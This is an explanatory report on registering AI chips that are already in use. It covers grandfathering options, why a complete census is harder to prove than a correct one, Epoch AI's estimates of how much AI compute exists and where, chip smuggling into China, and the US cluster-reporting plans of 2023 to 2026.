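# Registering AI chips that are already in use: compute registries, existing holdings and scattered capacity

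## What a compute registry records, and why chips already sold are the hard part

A compute registry is an official record of AI chips or clusters, their holders and their locations. A government or an international body keeps it up to date as the chips change hands, much like a vehicle register. Registering AI chips is difficult because companies, universities and governments had been buying them for years before anyone proposed recording the purchases.

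An AI chip is a processor built for the huge amount of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia's chips, the best known, are called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from graphics cards. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, one chip costs as much as a new car and draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Developers of large models connect thousands of chips into a cluster so that they can all work on one job. A data centre is the building, or part of a building, that houses the machines. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centres worldwide and think that only a small fraction hold AI chips.

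Governments want to know who holds AI chips for several reasons. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries, and without a record its officials cannot easily tell whether a chip has stayed where the buyer said it would. Several governments also place duties on AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Training runs of that size need large clusters, so a registry of clusters would show where they could happen. A treaty to limit AI development would need a stricter registry. Scher and Thiergart reason that governments could rule out a covert, dangerous project only if they could account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips were being used for something else.

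Electricity planning is another reason to keep records. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Malaysia's planned disclosure rules will cover both the electricity data centres consume and the number of GPUs they import, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The records needed depend on the purpose, since a grid planner needs little more than megawatts per site, while an export officer needs to know about individual chips.

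### What an entry contains

A basic entry lists the owner, site, chip type, quantity and serial numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds the ownership history, the declared use and any transfers between organisations or across borders.

Serial numbers let an inspector tell whether a holder's machines are the same ones as last year, which a count alone cannot show. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a check that depends entirely on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, would pick serial numbers from the registry at random and tell the holders to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within a day or two. A chip that somebody had smuggled abroad would probably not arrive in time.

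Recording new sales is easier than registering chips already sold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that manufacturers put a unique identifier on each chip during production and that producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. By Scher and Thiergart's count, fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips, so tracking can begin at the factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates registries as feasible in the near term, partly because so few plants can make the chips.

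None of this applies to a chip that left the factory in 2023. The existing stock is the chips already sold and installed on the day a rule takes effect. Registering them requires a census, which is a one-time count. Scher and Thiergart put the existing stock in the millions and knew of no central tracking of it.

BIS holds export licence applications and shipping records that list quantities and end users, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these show cumulative shipments, not which chips are in a given building today. Owners have since moved chips, resold them and thrown broken ones away. Ordinary US record-keeping rules do not require anyone to keep an inventory log. One US scheme for approved foreign data centres did require logs and twice-yearly reports, but the government abolished it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

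### Two units of computing capacity

Counting chips alone is misleading, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

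US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s), multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 runs at about 990 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16 = 15,840. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, notes that this is almost ten times the level at which export controls begin to apply.

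Dividing a chip's TPP by 15,840 therefore gives its rough size in H100-equivalents. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*, so it counts as about 1.3 H100-equivalents. The choice of unit seldom changes much, since a chip can usually perform about twice as many operations when the numbers it works on are half as long. However, both units come from specification sheets, and real performance can differ.

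### Four ways to treat chips that people already own

A government writing a new rule has to decide how to treat chips that people already own, and the choice matters. Suppose a university owns 200 H100s that it bought from a reseller two years ago, and the government now requires anyone with 100 or more AI chips to register them and hold a licence.

It could exempt the 200 chips for good. The university would then file nothing for them, and if it bought 150 more next year, the registry would list only those 150. Exempting existing holdings is called grandfathering, whether the exemption is permanent or has an end date. A permanent exemption avoids the need for a census, and its defenders can argue that old chips soon stop mattering. Sales growth gives that argument some support. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5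 a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at that pace and nobody scraps anything, today's chips will make up 40% of the world's AI computing power in a year, 16% in two years and about 6% in three.

But anyone who wanted to avoid detection would then know which chips to buy second-hand. Old chips also remain useful. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

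A government could instead exempt the chips for a transition period of, say, twelve months, which gives existing holders time to declare them, obtain a licence or stop using them. Nothing would change for the university during that year, but afterwards it would need both a registry entry and a licence. Real transition periods can be much shorter. A US rule of November 2026 gives data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence.

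Under a declaration-only rule, a university with 200 chips submits their serial numbers and never needs a licence for them. The government gets a census of existing chips, and honest holders have little reason not to register. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue for registering data-centre chips down to a comparatively low threshold. They say the registry would cost little to run and would make it much easier to extend oversight to those chips later if they proved more dangerous than expected. But the prospect of later oversight might discourage wary owners from registering.

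Finally, the full rule could apply at once. The university would need a licence from the day the rule took effect, and until it had one it would have to switch the cluster off or break the law. This leaves no gap on paper, but the regulator would receive every application in the same few weeks, and only the owners who obeyed the rule would have machines sitting idle while they waited.

### Correct is easier to prove than complete

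Unless the exemption is permanent, the government eventually receives a declaration from the university and has to decide whether to believe it. The declaration is correct if what it says is true, and complete if it includes everything the university should have declared.

The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. IAEA (2013) describes the agency's right and obligation to verify that declared material has stayed in its declared use (correctness) and that no undeclared activity exists (completeness). The agency's early inspections concentrated on particular facilities, which Avellar and Grunewald count among the reasons it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In 1995 its board reaffirmed that safeguards agreements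 should cover completeness as well as correctness, according to a history by the US Department of Energy (2021).

Checking that a registry's entries are correct is a finite job. If 20 of the university's 200 declared chips are somewhere else, an inspector who asks to see 20 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has about an 89% chance of finding at least one missing. Holders can try to fool the inspector. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount that the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already left. They propose that inspectors test whether the equipment works and look for tampered labels.

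If the university also has 50 undeclared chips in a rented room across town, an inspector who samples from the declared list will never find them, however large the sample. To prove that the list is complete, the inspector would have to show that there are no chips anywhere else, and there is no limit to the places they could be. An article in the IAEA's Bulletin concludes that nobody can deal with the completeness problem effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state under inspection.

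Inspectors can compare the declaration with information that the holder does not control. The nuclear agency draws on government documents, scientific literature and tips from other states, according to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*. For AI chips, the obvious equivalent is the seller's sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would start from several years of these records. Heat and electricity use also reveal the largest sites, since a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. The 50 chips in the rented room would draw about 50 kilowatts, or perhaps 100 with cooling and other overheads, which is far harder to notice.

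Researchers disagree about how much a census would miss. Aarne and Petrie think it could reach very high coverage relatively easily, because a fairly small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of data-centre chips. They accept that perfect coverage would be very hard, partly because governments can pressure companies to falsify records. Scher and Thiergart expect the initial count to be quite difficult and hope to locate "a significant fraction" of existing chips. The two pairs may disagree partly because they mean different things by coverage. A census could capture most of the computing power from a short list of companies and still miss most of the holders. That would be good enough for a grid planner but might not be for a treaty. Scher and Thiergart worry that a country could secretly link several sites of around 5,000 chips each for one large training run.

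### Hosts that do not know what they house

Declaring chips also requires somebody to know which chips are where. Many data centres offer colocation, which means they rent space and power to customers who bring their own machines. The operator knows how many racks a customer has and how much electricity they use, but may not know which chips are inside. The customer may be a cloud company that rents out computing time, possibly to a reseller with customers of its own. The owner of the chips, the owner of the building and the person running the model can then be three separate parties in three countries.

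Malaysia had this problem in November 2026, when its trade ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers based in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found that understandable because nobody had previously required operators to disclose this information and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. He also said colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) likewise notes that the location of a cluster in its data does not establish who uses it.

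The manufacturer may not know where its chips are either. Nvidia now requires smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their GPUs are, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Under Scher and Thiergart's wording, data-centre operators register the chips they own, so a pure colocation landlord, which owns none, would have nothing to register. A registry could instead require the chip owner to file, or require landlord and tenant to file separately so that officials can compare the two forms.

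### Why the count takes time

Census lag is the time between adopting a registry and having a substantially complete count. Part of that time goes to writing definitions before counting can start. Aarne and Petrie say officials would have to decide which chips are relevant to AI, whether to leave out consumer graphics cards, what counts as a data centre, and which clusters need extra oversight. A small change in a definition can bring in many more people. When US officials wanted to control weaker data-centre chips in 2023, a total processing performance (TPP) threshold of 1,600 on its own would also have caught gaming chips, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

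Next, officials have to find the holders. Avellar and Grunewald name only three major distributors, but those mostly sell through a diffuse network of smaller resellers around the world, and tracing every chip through their sales records would not be feasible. Some holders will not reply. A few of them will be hiding something and others will never have read the letter, and officials cannot tell the difference without visiting. Checking the replies takes longer still, since on-site inspections need a lot of labour and BIS has a small budget and outdated technology.

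People keep buying chips while a census is under way. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, about 37% of the world's AI computing power at the end of a six-month census would have been added since it began, and 60% at the end of a year-long one. A government can avoid most of this problem by recording new sales from the first day, so that the census only has to find a fixed set of older chips. But an older chip that changes hands during the count can still be registered twice or not at all.

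## How much AI compute exists: Epoch AI's counts from outside

No government has published a complete count of the world's AI chips. The closest thing to one comes from Epoch AI, which has no legal power to demand information, so its staff work from company accounts, press announcements, building permits and satellite photographs. They know fairly well how much AI compute (computing capacity) exists, but much less about where it is.

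### The total comes from sales

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI estimates how much of it came from each chip model and divides that amount by the model's average price. For the last quarter of 2023, this gives about 422,000 H100s and H200s (with a 90% range of 356,000 to 501,000) at roughly $25,000 each. Epoch adds up the quarters to get a total for Nvidia. It uses other evidence for Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which disclose less.

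According to Epoch AI, these five designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, with an estimated combined capacity of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The two figures match by coincidence. Google and Amazon have made millions of chips weaker than an H100, and Nvidia's newest chips are much stronger, so the average chip is roughly equivalent to one H100. If a chip takes about three months to get from sale to operation, perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025.

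In most of the 90% ranges, the high end is about twice the low end. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia has disclosed some shipment totals, and least confident in its Amazon figures. A note in the data cautions against taking the Huawei ranges "too literally". The total leaves out smaller chip designers and everything sold before 2022, and for AMD, Amazon and Huawei it starts only in 2024. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract chips that owners have scrapped.

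These figures are for the end of 2025, and the stock has grown a lot since. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped enough of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone to equal about 2 million H100s. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold over 2026, in line with recent sales growth, it will end the year at about 50 million H100-equivalents.

### A list of clusters finds about a tenth of it

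Sales totals don't show where chips are installed. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues tried to locate some of them by running automated Google searches and going through existing lists of supercomputers. They then looked up each candidate by hand for its chips, owner, location and starting date. To qualify, a system had to be on one campus and, when it began operating, have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed about 2,000 similar chips. The team found 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025, plus 225 older ones.

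The team estimates that the list covers 10–20% of the capacity that should be on it. The list covers about 10% of all AI chips produced up to 2025.

The size threshold cannot explain much of this shortfall, since the list misses at least four-fifths of the capacity even among systems that meet it. The main reason is that owners do not have to publish anything. Google uses nearly all its TPUs itself and rarely says where they are. The list includes only about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs, even though outsiders had most reason to look for those. Coverage of China is also poor, and Federal Reserve (2026) staff labelled the Chinese figures lower bounds when they charted the data.

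The alternatives also have problems. The Top500 ranking of supercomputers depends on voluntary submissions, and commercial databases of data centres are closed to the public.

The list seems to get the broad proportions right. It puts 75% of capacity in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch's later estimate, which uses customs records and Chinese production data and covers chips supplied since 2022, gives 72% and about 10%. So a sample of a tenth can be good enough for charting trends, and one draft treaty bases its timetable for registering clusters on this list, but a registry is supposed to include the other nine-tenths as well.

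The 1% rule also excludes larger and larger clusters as the largest site grows. Epoch now puts the largest site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, so under the same rule a cluster opening today would need almost 15,000 to qualify. The list would leave out a new cluster of 10,000 H100s, which would have been very large by the standards of 2022.

### Satellites find the big sites

Epoch can find out much more about large data centres, because they are hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, staff pick candidate sites from announcements, news reports, social media and the cluster list. They then study each site using satellite images and permit documents, and sometimes drone or thermal images.

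Epoch estimates how much electricity the computing hardware can draw. If it knows the type and number of chips, it multiplies the count by the power each chip's server needs. Otherwise it may infer the power from the cooling equipment visible outside, which is less reliable. About 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so a site listed at 300 megawatts (MW) would usually have between about 215 and 420 MW.

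In September 2026 this tracking covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute at just 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is far better coverage than the cluster list ever had. By the end of November, Epoch was tracking 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts for computing hardware.

The method gets weaker as sites get smaller. Epoch generally includes a site only if its hardware will draw about 100 MW once complete. The first Colossus ran 200,000 chips on about 300 MW. At that ratio a 100 MW site holds about 67,000 chips, so a building with tens of thousands of H100s could fall below the threshold. Epoch uses a lower threshold outside the United States to balance its coverage, but only three of the 86 sites were in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the same data, attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify and warns against reading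 it as a measure of Chinese construction.

Even the figures for big sites can change within weeks. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI listed Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, at about 946 MW, second to an Amazon site in Indiana. Later that month Epoch ranked it first, at 1,246 MW. Whether the site had grown or Epoch had improved its estimate, an annual declaration would not have shown the change.

### Five companies own most of it

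Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Google holds about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, and roughly three-quarters of that is its own TPUs.

Epoch works this out from company statements, financial disclosures and public analyst research, so these estimates are less certain than the sales totals. They also cover only ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most developers of leading models do not own the chips they use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had access to fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, mostly through other companies' hardware.

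This concentration makes a census easier, because a government could write to the five big owners about chips that an outsider has to find by satellite. The sites Epoch tracks account for only 44% of the world's compute, while these five well-known companies own about 71%. Even if the five owned every tracked site, about 27% of the world's compute would belong to them and sit in places that Epoch does not track. The true figure is probably higher, since Colossus 2 and some other tracked sites have other owners. This estimate is rough because the two percentages are nine months apart.

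The remaining 29%, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, would be harder to register. Some of it belongs to known firms, such as xAI and the larger specialist cloud companies, but much falls into a category that Epoch calls "Other". Epoch AI's *Methodology* does not fully break down who is in that category.

Compute is also concentrated by site. The five largest data centres together have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, or around a tenth of the projected stock for the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is faster than total sales have grown. The largest sites are therefore getting easier to find, but none of these datasets shows how many small clusters exist, such as those with 100 to 1,000 chips.

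The American share of new compute rose from 60–63% a year in 2022 to 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's figures. China received about 18% of the chips over the whole period but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips were weaker on average. In a registry with one entry per chip, China's share of the entries would therefore be nearly twice its share of computing power.

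These shares count compute by where it is located, even when its users are in another country. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute from data centres abroad.

### Smuggled chips

Sales records give the wrong location for some chips. Smugglers get around US restrictions on sales to China by routing chips through front companies in other countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

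Epoch estimated this number in two ways. On the export side, it collected cases from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of that comes from two cases, the alleged Super Micro scheme and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported far more chips than inspectors found in its data centres. Epoch lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. This gave an estimate of 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

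On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each sells. Journalists had found dozens of sellers, some handling a few dozen chips a month and others taking orders for thousands. For 2024, the model uses 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The result was 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one from the export side.

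The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch's central assumption is that about a quarter of diverted compute has been detected, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. There is no good way to narrow this range, because researchers can only study smuggling that has been detected.

Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The draft treaty on superintelligence, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's 2024 figure and Epoch adapted its model of the black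 market.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on that route alone. The gap confirms that large numbers of servers entered China from Malaysia without being recorded as Malaysian exports, but it does not prove smuggling.

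Estimates of China's total stock are even rougher. Two ChinaTalk analysts separately estimated it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips rented abroad, one by adding up supply and the other by inferring what Chinese models must have needed. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the number as reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

Most of the smuggled chips were first bought in an ordinary sale, so a census built from sellers' records would list them at the first buyer's address.

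### What a registry of new sales would cover

How well a permanent exemption for old chips would work depends on how fast the stock doubles.

Call the stock on the starting date S, and suppose it doubles every T months. After t months the total is S × 2^(t/T). If nobody retires any chips, the old ones still supply S, so their share of the total is 2^(−t/T). The share installed since the start, which the registry would cover, is

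1 − 2^(−t/T).

Epoch's latest estimate is that the world's AI compute doubles every nine months. At that rate, the registry would cover about 60% of the total after one year (1 − 2^(−12/9)), about 84% after two years (1 − 2^(−24/9)) and 90% after two and a half.

The nine months is the doubling time for capacity sold per quarter, but the formula needs the doubling time for the whole stock. The two are the same if sales have grown at a steady rate for long enough. Growth has not been quite that steady, since Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions grew much faster in 2023, by a factor of about six. But the difference now seems small, because Epoch also reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which is a doubling time of 8.7 months.

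The bigger risk is that growth slows. Epoch sees some signs of this, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The table shows how much a slowdown would change the answer.

| Doubling time of the stock | Covered after 12 months | Covered after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (Epoch's earlier average since 2022) | 70% | 91% |
| 9 months (latest) | 60% | 84% |
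| 12 months | 50% | 75% |
| 18 months | 37% | 60% |

These are world averages, and the holders that a regulator worries about may be far from average. A company that cannot buy new chips legally adds to its stock slowly, so most of its compute could stay off the registry for years. Chips smuggled into China by 2025 would never appear in a sales registry that began in 2026.

A more basic objection is that the unregistered share shrinks because the total grows, while the unregistered quantity stays the same. If a registry of new sales had opened on 1 January 2026 and compute doubled every nine months, the world would have about 127 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and only 16% of them would be unregistered. But that 16% would be the same 20 million as on the first day, or more than 13 times the capacity of Colossus 2.

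Whether the share or the quantity matters depends on the registry's purpose. The share is a reasonable guide to who could compete with the leading AI companies, because old chips fall further behind every year. The quantity matters if officials want to rule out any secret training run above a fixed size, and 20 million H100-equivalents is enough for a great many such runs.

Waiting makes the quantity worse. If the same registry opened at the start of 2027, about 50 million H100-equivalents would already be outside it.

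It also matters a little whether a rule applies when a chip is sold or when its owner switches it on. About 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were probably not yet running, and only a rule that applied when a chip was switched on would have covered them.

### How long old chips stay in service

The stock of unregistered chips shrinks only when owners retire them, and nobody knows exactly when they do. Epoch calls the lifespan of AI hardware controversial, but thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service.

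The firmest evidence is about training. Chips were used for frontier training for 2.3 to 4.5 years after release, depending on the design. Across all notable models, the median was closer to two years. These figures mark when developers moved their most important work to newer chips, but the older chips can still do plenty of other work. In 2024, smugglers were still trading Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design. Epoch estimates that A100s made up about 17% of the AI chips smuggled into China that year, while the Washington think tank's estimate implies about a third.

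However, an owner who cannot get a bigger power connection has a strong reason to replace old machines, because Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100. If the owner sells the old chips, they may well go from a large site that Epoch can photograph to a small one that it cannot.

Most of the chips are too new to be retired soon. Epoch's quarterly figures for Nvidia and Google add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents sold in 2022 and 2023, or 8% of the total at the end of 2025. Including chips from other designers and earlier years would raise that share somewhat. Older chips make up a larger share of the number of chips than of the capacity. Nvidia sold nearly 900,000 A100s in those two years, which is over 4% of the 20 million chips but less than 1.5% of the capacity.

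About 20 million H100-equivalents existed when our hypothetical registry opened in January 2026. If every chip lasted exactly five years, about 92% of them would still be running, unregistered, at the end of 2028, and the last would stop running at the end of 2030.

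## United States plans to register large clusters and chips, 2023 to 2026

Between October 2023 and January 2025 the US government came close to running a registry of very large clusters. It ordered owners to report their clusters, sent out a mandatory survey and drafted a permanent reporting rule, but the rule never took effect. Two 2024 proposals from outside government would have registered individual chips instead.

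### The 2023 order covered clusters that already existed

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a broad order on AI policy, on 30 October 2023. One section gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster. Each report had to give the cluster's location and total computing power.

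The order covered existing clusters because it used the word "possess" and had no grandfathering clause for clusters. A company that had finished building one in 2022 therefore had to report it. The order required owners only to declare their clusters, not to get a licence.

The entries would have contained little detail, since the order did not ask for chip types, serial numbers or the names of customers. A separate part of the order told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

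### The threshold was about 50,000 H100s

The order left Commerce to define a large cluster and set a default definition to use until then. Under the default, a large cluster was a set of machines in one data centre, linked by network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), with a combined theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The equivalent number of chips is 10^20 divided by the number of operations one chip performs per second. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia also advertises a speed double the 8-bit figure, which the chip reaches only when it can skip zeros that fall in a fixed pattern, a technique called sparsity. The order did not specify which speed to use, so the number of chips can vary by a factor of four.

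| Speed used | H100s needed | Cost of the chips at $25,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 101,000 | $2.5 billion |
| 8-bit | about 50,500 | $1.3 billion |
| 8-bit with sparsity | about 25,000 | $0.6 billion |

The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests one of the two lower rows, and Commerce later ruled out sparsity, so the most natural reading is about 50,000 H100s. That was a very large cluster in 2023, equal to about 12% of the H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold in the last quarter of that year.

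Almost all the holdings that make a census difficult fell below this threshold. The university with 200 H100s reached 0.4% of it, and the 5,000-chip sites that worry Scher and Thiergart reached about a tenth. The threshold also applied to each cluster separately, so a company with 400,000 H100s in 40 unconnected clusters of 10,000 would not have had to report any of them.

Some clusters below the threshold could train models large enough to fall under a separate rule in the order, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of its theoretical speed could do that much 8-bit training in about five months. The owner would not have had to report this cluster, even though the developer would have had to report the model trained on it.

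A fixed threshold covers more clusters each year as chips get faster and sites get bigger. About 22,000 of Google's TPUv7s would now reach 10^20. If the threshold had stayed at that level, it would now cover roughly the American sites that Epoch AI already finds by satellite. But the order told Commerce to keep updating the threshold, and Commerce expected the updates to limit how many more companies had to report.

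### The survey went to companies officials already knew

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS, the export-control agency within Commerce, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". The order uses this term for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health.

A list drawn up that way could easily miss a company that owned a big cluster and only rented it out. But it included at least some of them, since Commerce received initial responses from major compute providers as well as AI developers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

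BIS had those responses by September 2024, less than eight months after it sent the survey. That is quick for a census, but this one covered very few companies. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and described them all as well-resourced technology companies. The lower bound of zero is odd, given that BIS had just surveyed the industry. Confidentiality may explain it, since the law behind the survey forbids BIS to publish companies' answers unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence. Outsiders therefore cannot check how complete the answers were.

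### The proposed rule may have left existing clusters out

In September 2024 BIS proposed replacing the one-off survey with permanent reporting. Under the draft in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email BIS every quarter if it had acquired a cluster above the threshold or planned to do so within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would then have 14 days to complete any incomplete answers and seven days to clarify answers if asked. Because companies would have had to declare their plans, BIS would often have known about a cluster before its owner switched it on.

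The draft kept the figure of 10^20 operations per second but changed the other conditions. It raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. It also dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, so several buildings with fast enough links between them could count as one cluster.

The draft rule covered existing clusters much less clearly than the order did. Its introduction repeated the order's word "possess", but the rule itself applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. Because a company comes into possession of a cluster only once, the rule, read literally, required nothing from a company that had owned its cluster for a year and had no plans for another.

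Outside readers interpreted the draft in different ways. *Commerce, BIS Proposes Rule To Require Reporting From Companies* (2024), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says it covers anyone "possessing" a large cluster. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, mentions only acquiring one.

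This would hardly have mattered at first, because BIS had already surveyed the companies most likely to own such clusters. Under the draft, the survey was the starting record, and companies that had completed it would have reported only additions and changes. It would have mattered if BIS had later lowered the threshold to, say, 10,000 H100s. Companies that already owned clusters of that size would not have been "coming into possession" of them, so BIS would probably have needed another survey to find those companies.

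It is also unclear how much BIS would have learned about the hardware. The draft requires questions about models, covering training plans, control of the finished model, safety test results, and other safety and security matters. It does not mention a cluster's location or total computing power, the two facts that the order demanded, among the required topics, although BIS was free to ask about them too. Officials seem to have been more interested in models. In FedScoop's *Commerce proposes new requirements for AI developers, cloud providers*, Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary of Commerce, describes the aim as a system "to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research".

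### How BIS could have checked the reports

BIS took its authority from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President ensure US industry can supply the country's defence. The act allows the government to demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. BIS had long used it to survey defence-related industries, typically about employment, finances and supply chains. BIS justified the new reports by saying that weapons makers increasingly rely on AI, so the government needed to know which companies could build advanced models and which had the hardware to do it.

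These powers would have let inspectors visit a data centre and count the machines, but the draft did not plan any visits. It provided for sending back incomplete forms, but that would not have uncovered an undeclared cluster. A company that had filed a notice would have had to confirm for the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report, but if a company had never filed, BIS could not have told whether it was hiding a cluster or didn't own one.

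The rule was also limited to US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. A Malaysian company with 60,000 H100s in Malaysia would not have had to report them.

The work of reporting was not much of an obstacle. BIS estimated that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of work for one person. A lower threshold would bring in far more companies, many of them without a compliance department, and the total hours would rise.

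BIS asked for comments on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds and how to store such sensitive data safely. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and BIS never finalised the rule. BIS was no longer instructed to collect reports, but its power to run surveys came from the Defense Production Act, so at that point it could have run another one without a new law.

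### Registering chips at the factory

A chip registry could in principle cover the small holdings that Biden's order ignored. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, April 2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, examined a registry in which manufacturers would register each advanced chip and owners would report every transfer.

Cheng thought the manufacturers' part would be easy to enforce, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips and the government would have to deal with only two or three companies. The 95% figure excludes chips that companies design and keep for their own use. A registry limited to companies that sell chips would miss the TPUs that Google keeps, which make up nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute.

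Registration at the factory misses chips that have already left it. Requiring owners to report transfers could add some of these chips to the registry, if the rule covered older models as well as new ones. Each old chip would then be registered the next time it was sold. This would help against smuggling by covering the second-hand market, but it would miss chips that stayed with their original owner, even if a company had bought 50,000 H100s and kept them all.

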